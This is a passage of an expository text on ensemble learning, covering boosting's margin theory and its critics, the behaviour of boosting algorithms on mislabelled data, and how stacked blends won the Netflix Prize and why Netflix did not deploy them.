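Bagged trees can be trained in any order or all at once because no tree depends on another, whereas each boosted member depends on every member before it. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) gives an artificial example in which this dependence helps. Each input consists of seven bits, and each bit independently matches the true class 90% of the time. The base learner picks the single bit that best predicts the class in its training set. One bit is wrong 10% of the time, while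 a majority vote of all seven is wrong only 0.3% of the time. But in any one training set of 500 examples, a few bits happen to look slightly better than the rest, so the base learner picks those same bits on most of the bootstrap resamples. Bagging reduced the error only to 5.6%, whereas boosting reduced it to 0.6%.

Boosting can also reduce bias, which averaging members from one procedure cannot do. On an artificial problem called ringnorm, stumps had an error rate of 40.6% alone, 41.4% with bagging and 12.2% with boosting. By Breiman's definitions, boosting reduced the stumps' bias from 32.3% to 2.7% and raised their variance slightly, from 6.7% to 8.0%, although he had argued that boosting works mainly by reducing variance.

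### Why the test error kept falling

Schapire and colleagues also boosted C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on the letter-recognition data. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%, and 1,000 bagged trees had 6.6%. Boosting reduced the training error to zero after only five trees, when the test error was 8.4%. The training error could fall no further, but the test error dropped to 3.1% by round 1,000, even though the classifier then had over two million decision nodes.

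Existing theory predicted the opposite. Freund and Schapire's first bound on the test error was the training error plus a term that grows roughly as √(Td/n), where d is the VC dimension of the members. After round 5, only T was changing, so the bound rose with every tree. Boosting does sometimes overfit, as Freund and Schapire acknowledge in *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (1999), but early experimenters often saw no overfitting even after thousands of rounds.

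The 1998 explanation is that the training error doesn't measure how decisive the vote is. The margin does, and is defined as the right class's lead as a share of all votes cast. The three stumps above cast 2.05 votes in total, so the margins are 0.46 for the points at 1 and 2, 0.21 for those at 3 and 4, and 0.32 for the point at 5. In a fourth round, AdaBoost would give these points weights of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.2 each, respectively. The examples with the narrowest margins would get the most weight, even though the vote already classifies every example correctly. On the letters data, 7.7% of training examples had margins below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100.

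Schapire and colleagues then proved a bound on the test error that uses margins. For two classes and a finite set H of possible members, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every weighted vote satisfies

test error ≤ L + c·√(K + ln(e/δ)/n), where K = ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n)

- L is the share of training examples with a margin of at most θ. The bound holds for any θ between 0 and 1, and a higher θ raises L but lowers K.
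- ln|H| measures how many different members the base learner could have produced. Richer members need more data.
- θ²n means that halving the margin has the same effect on this denominator as losing three-quarters of the training examples.
- δ is the chance that the training set is unrepresentative, and its term is usually small. The constant c is the same for all problems.

The bound does not depend on the number of rounds. Suppose we draw N members at random, in proportion to their voting weights, and give them equal votes. If N is about (ln n)/θ², this committee nearly always agrees with the full vote wherever the full vote's margin is above θ. There are at most |H|^N such committees, few enough that with enough data, training error is a good guide to test error for all of them at once. A vote of 1,000 trees with wide margins therefore gives nearly the same predictions as a much smaller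 committee.

Voting does not always have this smoothing effect. Schapire and colleagues describe rules that each pick out one training example and predict the opposite class everywhere else. With some constant rules added, a vote among at most 2n of them can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no reason to expect accuracy on new inputs. The margins in this case are only about 1/n, too small for the bound to guarantee accuracy.

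### Breiman's counterexample

If margins explain the accuracy of boosting, an algorithm that produces larger margins should be more accurate. In 1999, Breiman built arc-gv to make the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible. It differs from AdaBoost only in that it subtracts ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) from α, the number of votes a member gets, where ρ is the ensemble's smallest margin so far. With ρ = 0.3, for example, a member with a weighted error of 35% gets no votes, whereas AdaBoost would give it 0.31.

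Breiman also proved a sharper bound for when every training example has a margin above θ. The error is then at most proportional to K instead of √K, apart from the small δ term. With 10,000 examples, a million possible members and θ = 0.5, K is 0.05 and √K is 0.23. This suggested that the smallest margin was what mattered. But in his experiments arc-gv had a worse test error than AdaBoost, even though its margins were larger on 98% of the training data, according to *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (Grønlund, Larsen and Mathiasen, 2019). Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was in serious doubt.

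Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the comparison and got the same result. Breiman had tried to hold the complexity of the members constant by giving every tree the same number of leaves. Reyzin and Schapire also used trees with 16 leaves, and they measured how deep the trees were. These are averages over ten trials of 500 rounds, with test error in per cent:

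| Data set | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 2.46 | 3.04 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 0.77 | 0.97 | 3.46 | 7.69 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
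| DNA splice sites | 0.42 | 0.46 | 3.18 | 3.45 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

The arc-gv trees were deeper than the AdaBoost trees on every data set. Far more 16-leaf trees are possible when branches can be long, so ln|H| is effectively larger. The individual arc-gv trees also overfitted more: on the breast cancer data, the gap between test and training error was 4.1 points for an arc-gv tree and 3.5 for an AdaBoost tree. Margin theory predicts a lower error from larger margins only if the members are equally complex, and the arc-gv trees were more complex.

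This reply is convincing for breast cancer, but much less so for the digits 1 and 7. On the digits, arc-gv's error rate was almost twice AdaBoost's, yet its trees were only 0.06 levels deeper, and the gap between their test and training error was 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 for AdaBoost's trees.

Reyzin and Schapire then switched to stumps, which are all about equally complex. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five data sets, by at most 0.7 points. Its average margins were also much larger, between 0.20 and 0.36, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for arc-gv. Arc-gv's focus on the smallest margin had made most of the others smaller, so margin theory no longer predicted that it would have the lower test error, and the stumps were a weak test of the theory. A decisive test would need members of fixed complexity with which arc-gv gets larger margins overall, and Reyzin and Schapire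 could not find any.

Breiman's sharper bound still needed an answer. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) proved one that is sharper again and depends on more than the smallest margin. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, obtained an improvement using only the quantities in the 1998 bound. Leaving out the δ terms, it is

test error ≤ L + c·(√(L·K) + K)

If no training example has a margin of θ or less, L is zero and this bound has the same form as Breiman's. If a few do, the bound gets only slightly worse. A classifier whose smallest margin is tiny can therefore still have a good guarantee, as long as most of its margins are large.

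### What the tight bound settles

*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, November 2025) closed the remaining gap for finite H. It replaced the factor ln n in K with ln(e/L) under the square root and with ln(θ²n/ln|H|) in the last term. The gain is modest. With the numbers used above, L = 0.01 and every constant set to 1, the 1998 bound is 0.24, Gao and Zhou's is 0.08 and the new one is 0.06.

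More importantly, the new bound matches a lower bound from 2020. For almost any combination of L, θ, n and the size of H, there is a learning problem on which some weighted vote has an error as high as the new bound, up to a constant factor. Nobody can therefore prove a substantially better guarantee from these quantities alone. The lower bound does not cover training sets exponentially larger than the number of possible members would normally require. For infinite sets of members, such as trees that can split at any real number, theorists use the VC dimension in place of ln|H|, and a logarithmic gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

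A tight worst-case bound can still be far above the error on real data. For the digits 1 and 7, Reyzin and Schapire used 1,000 training images of 14 × 14 pixels with four intensity levels. There are 588 possible ways to split on such an image, which allows roughly 10⁵³ trees with 16 leaves. AdaBoost's smallest margin averaged 0.88. With the constant set to 1, Breiman's bound is 110%, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, and the new bound is about 29%. The actual test error was 0.96%. The bound cannot be much improved in general, so something other than the margins and the number of possible trees must explain the 28-point gap, presumably the structure of these images and trees. In 1998, Schapire and colleagues had already doubted that any theory covering every data set and base learner could predict performance accurately.

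Researchers have also used margins to show that AdaBoost is not an optimal way to turn a weak learner into a strong one. If every member has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ, AdaBoost eventually gives every training example a margin proportional to γ. The margin bounds then limit its test error to about d·ln(γ²n/d)/(γ²n). As Larsen and Schalburg recount, Høgsgaard and others proved in 2023 that AdaBoost's error does reach this level on some problems, while other boosting algorithms avoid the logarithmic factor. With d = 10, γ = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, that factor is 4.6. The proof concerns the hardest problems, so AdaBoost does not necessarily make 4.6 times as many mistakes on ordinary ones.

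Grønlund and colleagues studied how many members an ensemble needs for its smallest margin to come within v of the best possible. Earlier algorithms needed a number proportional to log(n)/v², where n is the number of training examples, and other researchers had conjectured that this was the minimum. Grønlund and colleagues found an algorithm that needs only log(nv²)/v², and proved that no algorithm can do better, up to a constant. For a million examples and v = 0.01, that is a third as many members.

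### Gradient boosting

Around 2000, statisticians found another way to describe AdaBoost. Let F(x) be the running total of votes for + minus votes for − on input x, and let y be the true class, +1 or −1. AdaBoost reduces the sum of e^(−yF(x)) over the training examples, one member at a time. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, shows that the α in step 3 is the step size that reduces this sum the most for the chosen member.

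Gradient boosting applies the same idea to any loss with a usable derivative. In each round, the algorithm calculates the derivative of each training example's loss with respect to its current prediction. It fits a small regression tree to the negatives of these derivatives, so the tree predicts which way each prediction should move. It then adds a scaled-down copy of the tree to the total.

For squared error, the negative derivative is proportional to the remaining error. Suppose three houses have prices of 10, 14 and 21. The first prediction is their mean, 15, which leaves errors of −5, −1 and 6. A tree with one split might group the two cheaper houses and predict an error of −3 for them and 6 for the third. Adding half of each predicted error to the first prediction gives 13.5, 13.5 and 18, and reduces the sum of squared errors from 62 to 21.5. The next tree is fitted to the remaining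 errors.

Jerome Friedman, who developed much of the method, found that adding only a small fraction of each tree worked well in practice. Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, offered a reason based on margins. With the exponential loss and similar losses, scaling down the steps brings the smallest margin close to its maximum. Given the results with arc-gv, though, a large smallest margin is hardly enough to explain good accuracy.

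Grønlund and colleagues found some support for the wider margin theory in LightGBM, an open-source gradient booster. They trained a large ensemble, then removed members in a way that nearly preserved all the margins. The reduced ensemble had better margins and a lower test error than a LightGBM ensemble trained directly at the smaller size. Margins may not be the whole reason, however, because the reduced ensemble had started out larger. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) treats the experiments with stumps as evidence for margin theory, but concludes that margins do not fully account for gradient boosting.

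The choice of loss also determines how much weight a badly misclassified example gets. If the vote total is 5 in favour of the wrong class, the exponential loss has a derivative of size e⁵, or about 148. For the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yF)), the size never exceeds 1. AdaBoost therefore gives far more weight to the examples it keeps getting wrong than boosting with the logistic loss does, which is harmful if those examples are mislabelled.

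## Boosting on mislabelled data, from 2000

When a label is wrong, accurate members keep disagreeing with it, so AdaBoost keeps raising the example's weight.

Suppose that 5% of the labels in a training set are wrong, and that the vote so far favours the true class of every example by 3 votes. The margin, in votes, is then +3 for a correctly labelled example and −3 for a mislabelled one. An example's weight is the steepness of its loss at its margin. At −3, the weight is e³, or 20.1, with the exponential loss and 0.95 with the logistic loss. At +3, both weights are about 0.05. The mislabelled 5% therefore receive more than 95% of the total weight with the exponential loss and 51% with the logistic loss, even though the vote already predicts every true class.

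### Experiments with altered labels

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) compared AdaBoost, bagging and a method that picks each split at random from the 20 best. On 33 data sets with their original labels, AdaBoost was significantly more accurate than bagging on eight and less accurate on one. In nine of the data sets, Dietterich then gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows the number of these nine on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

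| Wrong labels | Against a single tree | Against bagged trees | Against randomised trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

With 20% of labels wrong, AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six data sets, while bagging did better than the single tree on seven and never did worse. Dietterich had picked these nine data sets because at least two of the methods differed on them, and the significance test finds differences somewhat too often, but neither problem could plausibly explain AdaBoost going from five wins over bagging to six losses.

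Dietterich also tracked the weights on a medical data set in which 560 of the 2,800 labels were wrong. The mislabelled fifth soon had half of the total weight. A tree that predicted every true class would then have a weighted error of one half, and AdaBoost would give it zero weight in the vote.

Wrong labels also made the bagged trees differ more from one another. Dietterich suggested, but did not test, that this happens because each resample omits about 37% of the examples and so leaves out a different set of wrong labels. The randomised trees all trained on every wrong label, and their diversity hardly changed.

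A year after this comparison was published, Breiman ran a milder test for his paper *Random Forests*. He changed 5% of the training labels in nine data sets, left the test labels alone and averaged the results over 50 random splits. On average, AdaBoost's error rate rose by 21% and a random forest's by 2%. Breiman found it curious that AdaBoost's increase varied so much, from 1.6% on the glass data to 48.9% on congressional voting records. Part of the variation arises because these are relative increases. AdaBoost's original error on the voting records was only about 4.8%, so the increase was about 2.3 percentage points. On the liver data, a 10.3% increase was about 3.2 points.

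### Four examples that defeat a convex booster

The logistic loss gives wrong labels less weight than the exponential loss, but Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that no convex potential can guarantee protection against random label noise, however little weight it gives wrong labels. A convex potential is a smooth loss that depends only on the margin, never curves downwards and never rises as the margin grows. It must also slope downwards at a margin of zero and approach zero for large margins. The exponential and logistic losses are both convex potentials.

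The data set has four examples, all of class +: one at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The ensemble has two members, which return the coordinates x₁ and x₂, and it predicts the sign of the weighted vote α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. A vote that uses only x₁ classifies all four examples correctly.

Now let each label be wrong with probability 10%. The correct label is still nine times as common as the wrong one at every position. With the logistic loss, γ = 0.02 is small enough to cause the failure:

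1. With clean labels, raising α₁ would increase every score and reduce every loss. With noise, the mislabelled copies of (1, 0) have a score of −α₁, so a large α₁ is expensive. The average loss at that position is lowest when α₁ is ln 9, or about 2.2.
2. At α₁ = 2.2 and α₂ = 0, the scores of the other three examples are only 0.04, so their losses are high.
3. Raising α₂ by 1 adds 0.1 to the score of the example at (0.02, 0.1), which Long and Servedio call the puller. It takes only 0.02 from each of the two at (0.02, −0.02), the penalisers.
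4. The average loss keeps falling as α₂ grows, until the penalisers' scores are below zero.

| Example | Copies | Position | Best score using only x₁ | Score at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 | (1, 0) | 2.49 | 2.45 |
| Puller | 1 | (0.02, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Penaliser | 2 | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.05 | −0.14 |

The lowest average loss is 0.561, with α₁ = 2.45 and α₂ = 9.27. The booster reaches this minimum but misclassifies both penalisers, which are two of the four examples. Every vote that classifies all four correctly has a loss of at least 0.574.

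Long and Servedio prove that for every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and ½, some γ produces this result. The right γ depends on the loss and the noise rate, so no single data set makes every booster fail. Stopping early does not help in general, because the four points can be rotated so that the booster reaches the bad solution in its first round. A fixed cap on the total voting weight does not help in general either. Long and Servedio show this with another data set, whose margins are so small that the loss is almost a straight line under the cap. The booster then gains as much by widening a correct margin as by fixing a mistake, and it gets nearly half of the examples wrong.

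These members return real numbers, whereas AdaBoost's usually return a class. Long and Servedio therefore built a similar problem with 21 binary features, where a simple majority vote of the features is always right. With 10% of the labels wrong, training error after 100 rounds was 33% for AdaBoost and 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss.

That problem is hard partly because the majority is narrow. On three-quarters of the examples, only 11 of the 21 features match the true class. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, also tried a version in which 13 features match. With 10% of labels wrong, AdaBoost's error against the true labels was 2%, compared with 23% when 11 matched.

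### Whether convexity is to blame

Many later papers took the theorem to mean that convex losses cannot cope with wrong labels. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) argues that the failure in this example comes from the model class, the set of functions that the booster can produce. The ideal prediction at all three positions is a 90% probability of +, which corresponds to a logistic score of 2.2. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ gives that score at all three, but a decision tree with no splits can.

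Mansour and colleagues wrote a boosting algorithm that can build several kinds of model with the same convex losses, and ran it on the noisy four-example data. Its weighted sums were no better than random guessing on the clean labels when γ was small. Its decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers reached the ideal prediction at every noise level tested, with each of four losses.

The argument is correct, but the failure on this data set is easy to avoid because all of its examples belong to one class. Adding a third member that always votes + would also fix the original booster. That change would not help on the problem with 21 features, where the two classes are equally common. Long and Servedio had also noted that a learner free to choose any function could avoid the failure by making every prediction with the same low confidence. The 2022 paper warns against blaming the model class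 alone, since the failure requires a particular combination of loss, algorithm and model. The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), says more bluntly that neither losses nor algorithms are to blame.

However, a richer model class does not protect AdaBoost from mislabelled data. Dietterich and Breiman both boosted full decision trees, which are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two coordinates, and AdaBoost still lost accuracy. It probably overfitted, because large trees can isolate single mislabelled examples and reproduce their labels. Long and Servedio's booster, by contrast, underfits. It fails even on its own training examples, so more data would not help.

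### Boosters that give up on examples

Freund's solution was to abandon convexity. His BrownBoost (2001) and its successor RobustBoost, from Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, reduce the weight of examples whose margins are very negative. In RobustBoost, an example with margin m has a weight of

exp(−(m − μ)² / (2σ²))

where μ and σ change during training. This is a bell curve, so the weight falls off on both sides of μ. By the end of training, the curve is so narrow that an example at −3 has practically no weight. Freund describes this as giving up on examples that are unlikely to come right. The user has to choose a target error, which is roughly the share of examples to give up on. With a target of zero, BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

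Freund tested RobustBoost on the 21-feature problem and on one where the class depends on whether five of 20 random inputs add up to at least 2.5. These are error rates against the true labels, in per cent:

| Problem | Wrong labels | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 features | 10% | 24.3 | 22.6 | 0.9 |
| Sum of five inputs | 10% | 11.5 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Sum of five inputs | 20% | 15.6 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

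Both problems are artificial, and Freund set the target error slightly above the noise rate, which he knew. When Cheamanunkul and colleagues ran RobustBoost on the 21-feature problem with 10% of labels wrong, a target of 12% gave zero error against the true labels, while a target of 8% gave 40% error. They proposed starting the target at zero and raising it whenever training stalls.

With this adjustment, the gains on real data were small. The methods were compared on satellite images by how often they scored a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With 20% of labels wrong and 4,504 training examples, the result was 96.8% for AdaBoost, 97.5% for BrownBoost and 97.2% for RobustBoost. With a quarter as many examples, AdaBoost was further behind, at 94.6%, compared with 96.1% for BrownBoost and 96.6% for RobustBoost. With clean labels and the full training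 set, AdaBoost was ahead, at 98.3%, compared with 97.7% for BrownBoost and 97.6% for RobustBoost.

Other losses outside the theorem's definition have a similar drawback. In *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) note that uniform random noise does not affect some of these losses, given enough data, but that these losses can give inaccurate results even when all the labels are right. One example is the straight-line loss 1 − m, which keeps falling as margins widen on examples that are already correct. Their method, RMBoost, minimises the worst error rate over a set of distributions that resemble the training data. It keeps every score between −½ and ½, so no example can have an extreme margin. Their guarantee covers any pattern of wrong labels, including deliberate tampering, but weakens as the share of wrong labels grows.

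### Gradient-boosted trees with noisy labels

Most boosting on tabular data now uses gradient-boosted trees. In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) trained XGBoost, a widely used implementation, on four data sets with up to 60% of the training labels wrong. Early in training, it mostly predicted the true class even for mislabelled examples. It then gradually learned the wrong labels and its accuracy on clean test labels fell, so stopping early helped. With 10% of labels wrong and the errors spread evenly over the other classes, predictions for the mislabelled examples were as likely to match the wrong label as the true one after about 95 rounds. This took only about 60 rounds when all the mislabelled examples of a class were given the same wrong label.

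Eisenbürger and colleagues conclude that gradient-boosted trees are naturally robust to wrong labels, whereas *ITBoost* (2026) calls them fundamentally susceptible because large gradients drive their training. The two views are compatible, because the logistic loss caps each example's gradient, which limits the damage a wrong label can do in any one round. But the gradients of correctly labelled examples shrink towards zero as the model learns them, so later rounds increasingly fit the wrong labels.

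If a modest share of the labels is wrong at random, gradient-boosted trees with the logistic loss and early stopping are therefore a reasonable choice, and AdaBoost is a poor one. If a large share is wrong, it makes sense to compare them with bagged trees, given Dietterich's results. The held-out labels used to decide when to stop will usually contain errors too, but these matter less than it might seem if they are random. With two classes and a share η of labels flipped at random, a true error rate of e appears as η + (1 − 2η)e. At η = 20%, true error rates of 10% and 15% appear as 26% and 29%, so the better model still has the lower measured error.

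This reassurance does not hold when the errors follow a pattern. If annotators often record one class as another, a model that repeats the mistake scores better on the held-out labels. Eisenbürger and colleagues did not test errors that concentrate on ambiguous inputs, although they describe these as the realistic case.

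## The Netflix Prize and competition ensembles, from 2006

Bagging and boosting normally build every member of an ensemble with the same procedure. In the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, the leading teams instead combined hundreds of predictors of different kinds and trained other models to weight them.

### The contest

In 2006, Netflix was mainly a DVD rental company. Customers rated films from one to five stars, and its Cinematch program used the ratings to recommend other films. That October, Netflix offered $1 million for predictions 10% more accurate than Cinematch's. It released 100,480,507 ratings, which 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. Most customers had rated a tiny fraction of the films, so a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would be almost 99% empty, as Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) note in *Statistical Significance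 of the Netflix Challenge*.

Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If a program predicts 3.5 and 4 stars for films that a customer rates 4 and 2, the errors are 0.5 and 2, their squares average 2.125, and the RMSE is 1.46.

Netflix withheld another 2.8 million ratings and secretly split them at random into a quiz set and a test set. Teams submitted predictions for all of them. A public leaderboard showed each team's error on the quiz set, but the prize depended on the test set, so nobody could win by tuning a program to the leaderboard. Teams also received a "probe" set of 1.4 million ratings with similar statistical properties to use in their own experiments.

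Predicting each film's average rating gave an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set. Cinematch scored 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set. The target was 0.8572, 10% below Cinematch's test score. Customers don't rate films consistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, and Feuerverger and colleagues think the target was close to that limit.

### How stacking works

Much of the progress came from matrix factorisation, which gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers. Suppose a film scores 0.9 for comedy and −0.5 for violence, and a customer's tastes for the two are 1.0 and −0.4. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.9 + 0.2, so the method predicts a rating 1.1 stars above the baseline. The algorithm learns these numbers from the ratings alone, and they may not correspond to recognisable qualities such as comedy.

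Nearest-neighbour methods instead average the customer's ratings of the most similar films. In *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009) explain why these methods work well alongside matrix factorisation. Nearest-neighbour methods pick up strong links among a few films, such as the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but most work best with 50 or fewer neighbours and so ignore many of a customer's ratings. Matrix factorisation uses all the ratings but tends to miss these close links.

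Stacking, which contestants also called blending, trains a second-level model to combine the members' predictions. The simplest such model is a linear regression that gives each member a fixed weight. It must be trained on predictions of ratings that the members did not train on, because otherwise a member that had memorised its training data would appear to make perfect predictions and receive nearly all the weight. The usual solution is to split the data into several parts and predict each part with a version of the member trained on the other parts.

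Netflix contestants had a simpler option because the probe set resembled the test set. They trained each member without the probe ratings, fitted the blending weights using all the members' predictions on the probe set, and then retrained the members with the probe ratings included. The weights were not strictly right for the retrained members, but Sill, Takacs and colleagues (2009), in *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking*, report that the procedure can work well in practice.

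They also let the weights vary from case to case. One method may be better for customers with thousands of ratings and another for customers with five. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the members' predictions and f₁, f₂ and so on are facts about the case, such as the logarithm of the number of ratings, the blended prediction is

b(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)·gᵢ(x), where wᵢ(x) = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ·fⱼ(x)

The formula is linear in the unknown numbers vᵢⱼ, so ordinary regression can still find them, with a penalty on large values to limit overfitting. For 119 members, fixed weights gave a test error of 0.8634. Adding 24 facts about each case lowered it to 0.8614 but required estimating almost 3,000 numbers instead of 119.

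### A blend of blends

The eventual winners, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, were a merger of three teams. At first, their members tuned each predictor to be as accurate as possible by itself. In late 2008, one of the three, BigChaos, instead began training predictors one after another and stopping each when its blend with all the earlier ones was most accurate, according to Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*. This often made a predictor less accurate by training it past its own best point, but it improved the ensemble. Nearest-neighbour methods were unremarkable individually but especially useful in the blend.

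The team then used neural networks and boosted trees as second-level models, each combining a different selection of predictors. A final linear regression combined about 820 sets of predictions, including these blends. Combining 18 of these sets was enough to pass the 10% mark on the quiz set, but 11 of the 18 were blends of many predictors.

The final regression used the quiz set, although the team had never seen its ratings. Let y be the true ratings and x one set of predictions, both with their averages subtracted. To find the weights, the regression needs the average product of x and y. For each rating,

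xy = ½(y² + x² − (y − x)²)

The average of y² was the variance of the quiz ratings, which contestants knew to be 1.274. The team could calculate the average of x² from its own predictions, and the average of (y − x)² was the square of the leaderboard RMSE. For example, if predictions have a variance of 0.5 and an RMSE of 0.90, the average of xy is ½(1.274 + 0.5 − 0.81), or 0.482. If these were the ensemble's only predictions, their best weight would be 0.482/0.5, or about 0.96.

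Fitting 820 weights this way risked overfitting the quiz set. *BellKor ensemble for recommendations* (2007), a blog post about an earlier blend of 107 results, had already warned that such ensembles were hard to explain and likely to overfit. Töscher and colleagues estimated that with 800 predictors, the quiz error would be about 0.0007 too low, and that penalising large weights reduced this gap by 0.0003. The winning entry improved on Cinematch by 10.09% on the quiz set and 10.06% on the test set. That is a difference in error of only about 0.0003, so overfitting was slight, though the blend was still hard to explain.

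### The finish in 2009

The merged team passed 10% on the quiz set on June 26, 2009, which gave everyone else 30 days to respond. Many of its rivals merged into a team called The Ensemble. On the last day, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8554 on the quiz set and The Ensemble then reached 0.8553, which put The Ensemble ahead on the leaderboard.

On the test set, the winners' error was 0.856704 and The Ensemble's was 0.856714. Only four decimal places counted under the rules, so the teams tied at 0.8567, and the winners won because they had submitted their entry earlier.

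Press accounts disagree about how much earlier the winning entry arrived. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) gives 24 minutes, and *Netflix awards $1M prize to improve movie picks* (2009) gives about ten. The winning entry arrived at 18:18:28 UTC, according to Netflix's announcement, quoted in *$1M Netflix Prize goes to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos* (2009). The contest closed at 18:42:37, according to the notice in Gizmodo's *Netflix Prize Competition Comes to a Thrilling Conclusion* (2009), so Fortune's 24 minutes was the time left in the contest. The Ensemble's entry came about 20 minutes after the winners' and four minutes before the close, as Piatetsky-Shapiro (2009) reported that week in *Netflix Prize contest dramatic finish*. Sill and colleagues, whose method was part of The Ensemble's solution, also give 20 minutes.

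### What Netflix used

Netflix never put the winning ensemble into service. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained why in an April 2012 post on the company's blog, which Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* quotes. *Big & Personal*, a 2013 conference paper by Amatriain, gives the same account. After the contest's first year, Netflix took the two best methods from the leading team's blend of 107: matrix factorisation, with an error of 0.8914, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, with an error of 0.8990. A linear blend of the two had an error of 0.88. Netflix adapted both methods to its own data and was still using them in 2013.

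If the blend was a simple average, we can use Krogh and Vedelsby's identity to calculate how much the two methods disagreed. Their squared errors average 0.801, and the blend's squared error is 0.774. The difference of 0.027 means the two predictions were typically about a third of a star apart.

Amatriain does not say which ratings these errors refer to. They are probably from the quiz set, since Feuerverger and colleagues give 0.8914 as the quiz score of an early matrix factorisation entry. An error of 0.88 is a 7.5% improvement on Cinematch's quiz error of 0.9514, or three-quarters of the 10% goal. The improvement is 7.6% if measured against Cinematch's test error.

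The table compares this blend with the larger ones. The figures for three results come from the 2007 winners' report, as quoted in *BellKor algorithm overview* (2008).

| Predictions combined | Quiz error | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation alone | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| The two methods Netflix used | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| 3 results (2007) | 0.8793 | 7.6% |
| 107 results (2007) | 0.8712 | 8.4% |
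| 207 results (2008) | 0.8616 | 9.4% |
| About 820 results (2009) | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

Blending 107 results instead of three gained less than one percentage point. The later gains came from better individual methods as well as from blending more of them. *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender*, a 2010 study by members of the winning team, lists a single extended form of matrix factorisation with an error of about 0.88, as good as the blend that Netflix used.

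Netflix tested some of the new methods from the final ensemble and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. It published no figures for the accuracy gain or the effort, so outsiders can't check the decision.

The contest programs handled 100 million ratings, whereas Netflix had more than five billion. They were also not designed to handle new ratings, which were arriving at about two million a day in 2009. Netflix solved both problems for two methods, but it would have had to repeat much of that work for each additional method. Some predictors in the winning ensemble also required a lot of computation. Ten of them each needed 34 separately trained models, a number the team chose because its cluster had 34 computers.

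Some of the accuracy achieved in the contest may also have been impossible to reproduce in a live service. Sill and colleagues report that the winning blend used the date of each rating it predicted and the number of films the customer rated that day. Netflix knew neither when deciding what to recommend, because the customer had not yet watched the film.

Netflix's business had also changed after it began streaming in 2007. DVD customers chose films days in advance, and the company learned their opinion of a film only if they rated it. Streaming customers wanted something to watch immediately and could try several films in an evening, and Netflix could see which ones they finished. The task was now to choose and order the films on the screen, and a predicted rating was only one of many inputs. In 2017, Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down, as it announced in *Goodbye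 Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

Yehuda Koren, one of the winners, argued in 2007 that reducing the error by even 1% noticeably changed which ten films a customer saw recommended. If so, the 2.8% reduction from 0.88 to 0.8554 would also have changed the recommendations noticeably, but the contest never measured whether people enjoyed the films more. Before the contest ended, Bell and colleagues, who included three of the winners, wrote that a few well-chosen methods are enough for an excellent practical system.

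### Later contests and tabular data

Large blends kept winning competitions. *A Linear Ensemble of Individual and Blended Models for Music Rating Prediction* describes the entry that took first prize in both tracks of KDD Cup 2011, a contest in predicting music ratings. Much like the Netflix winners, the entry combined individual models and nonlinear blends of them in a linear ensemble.

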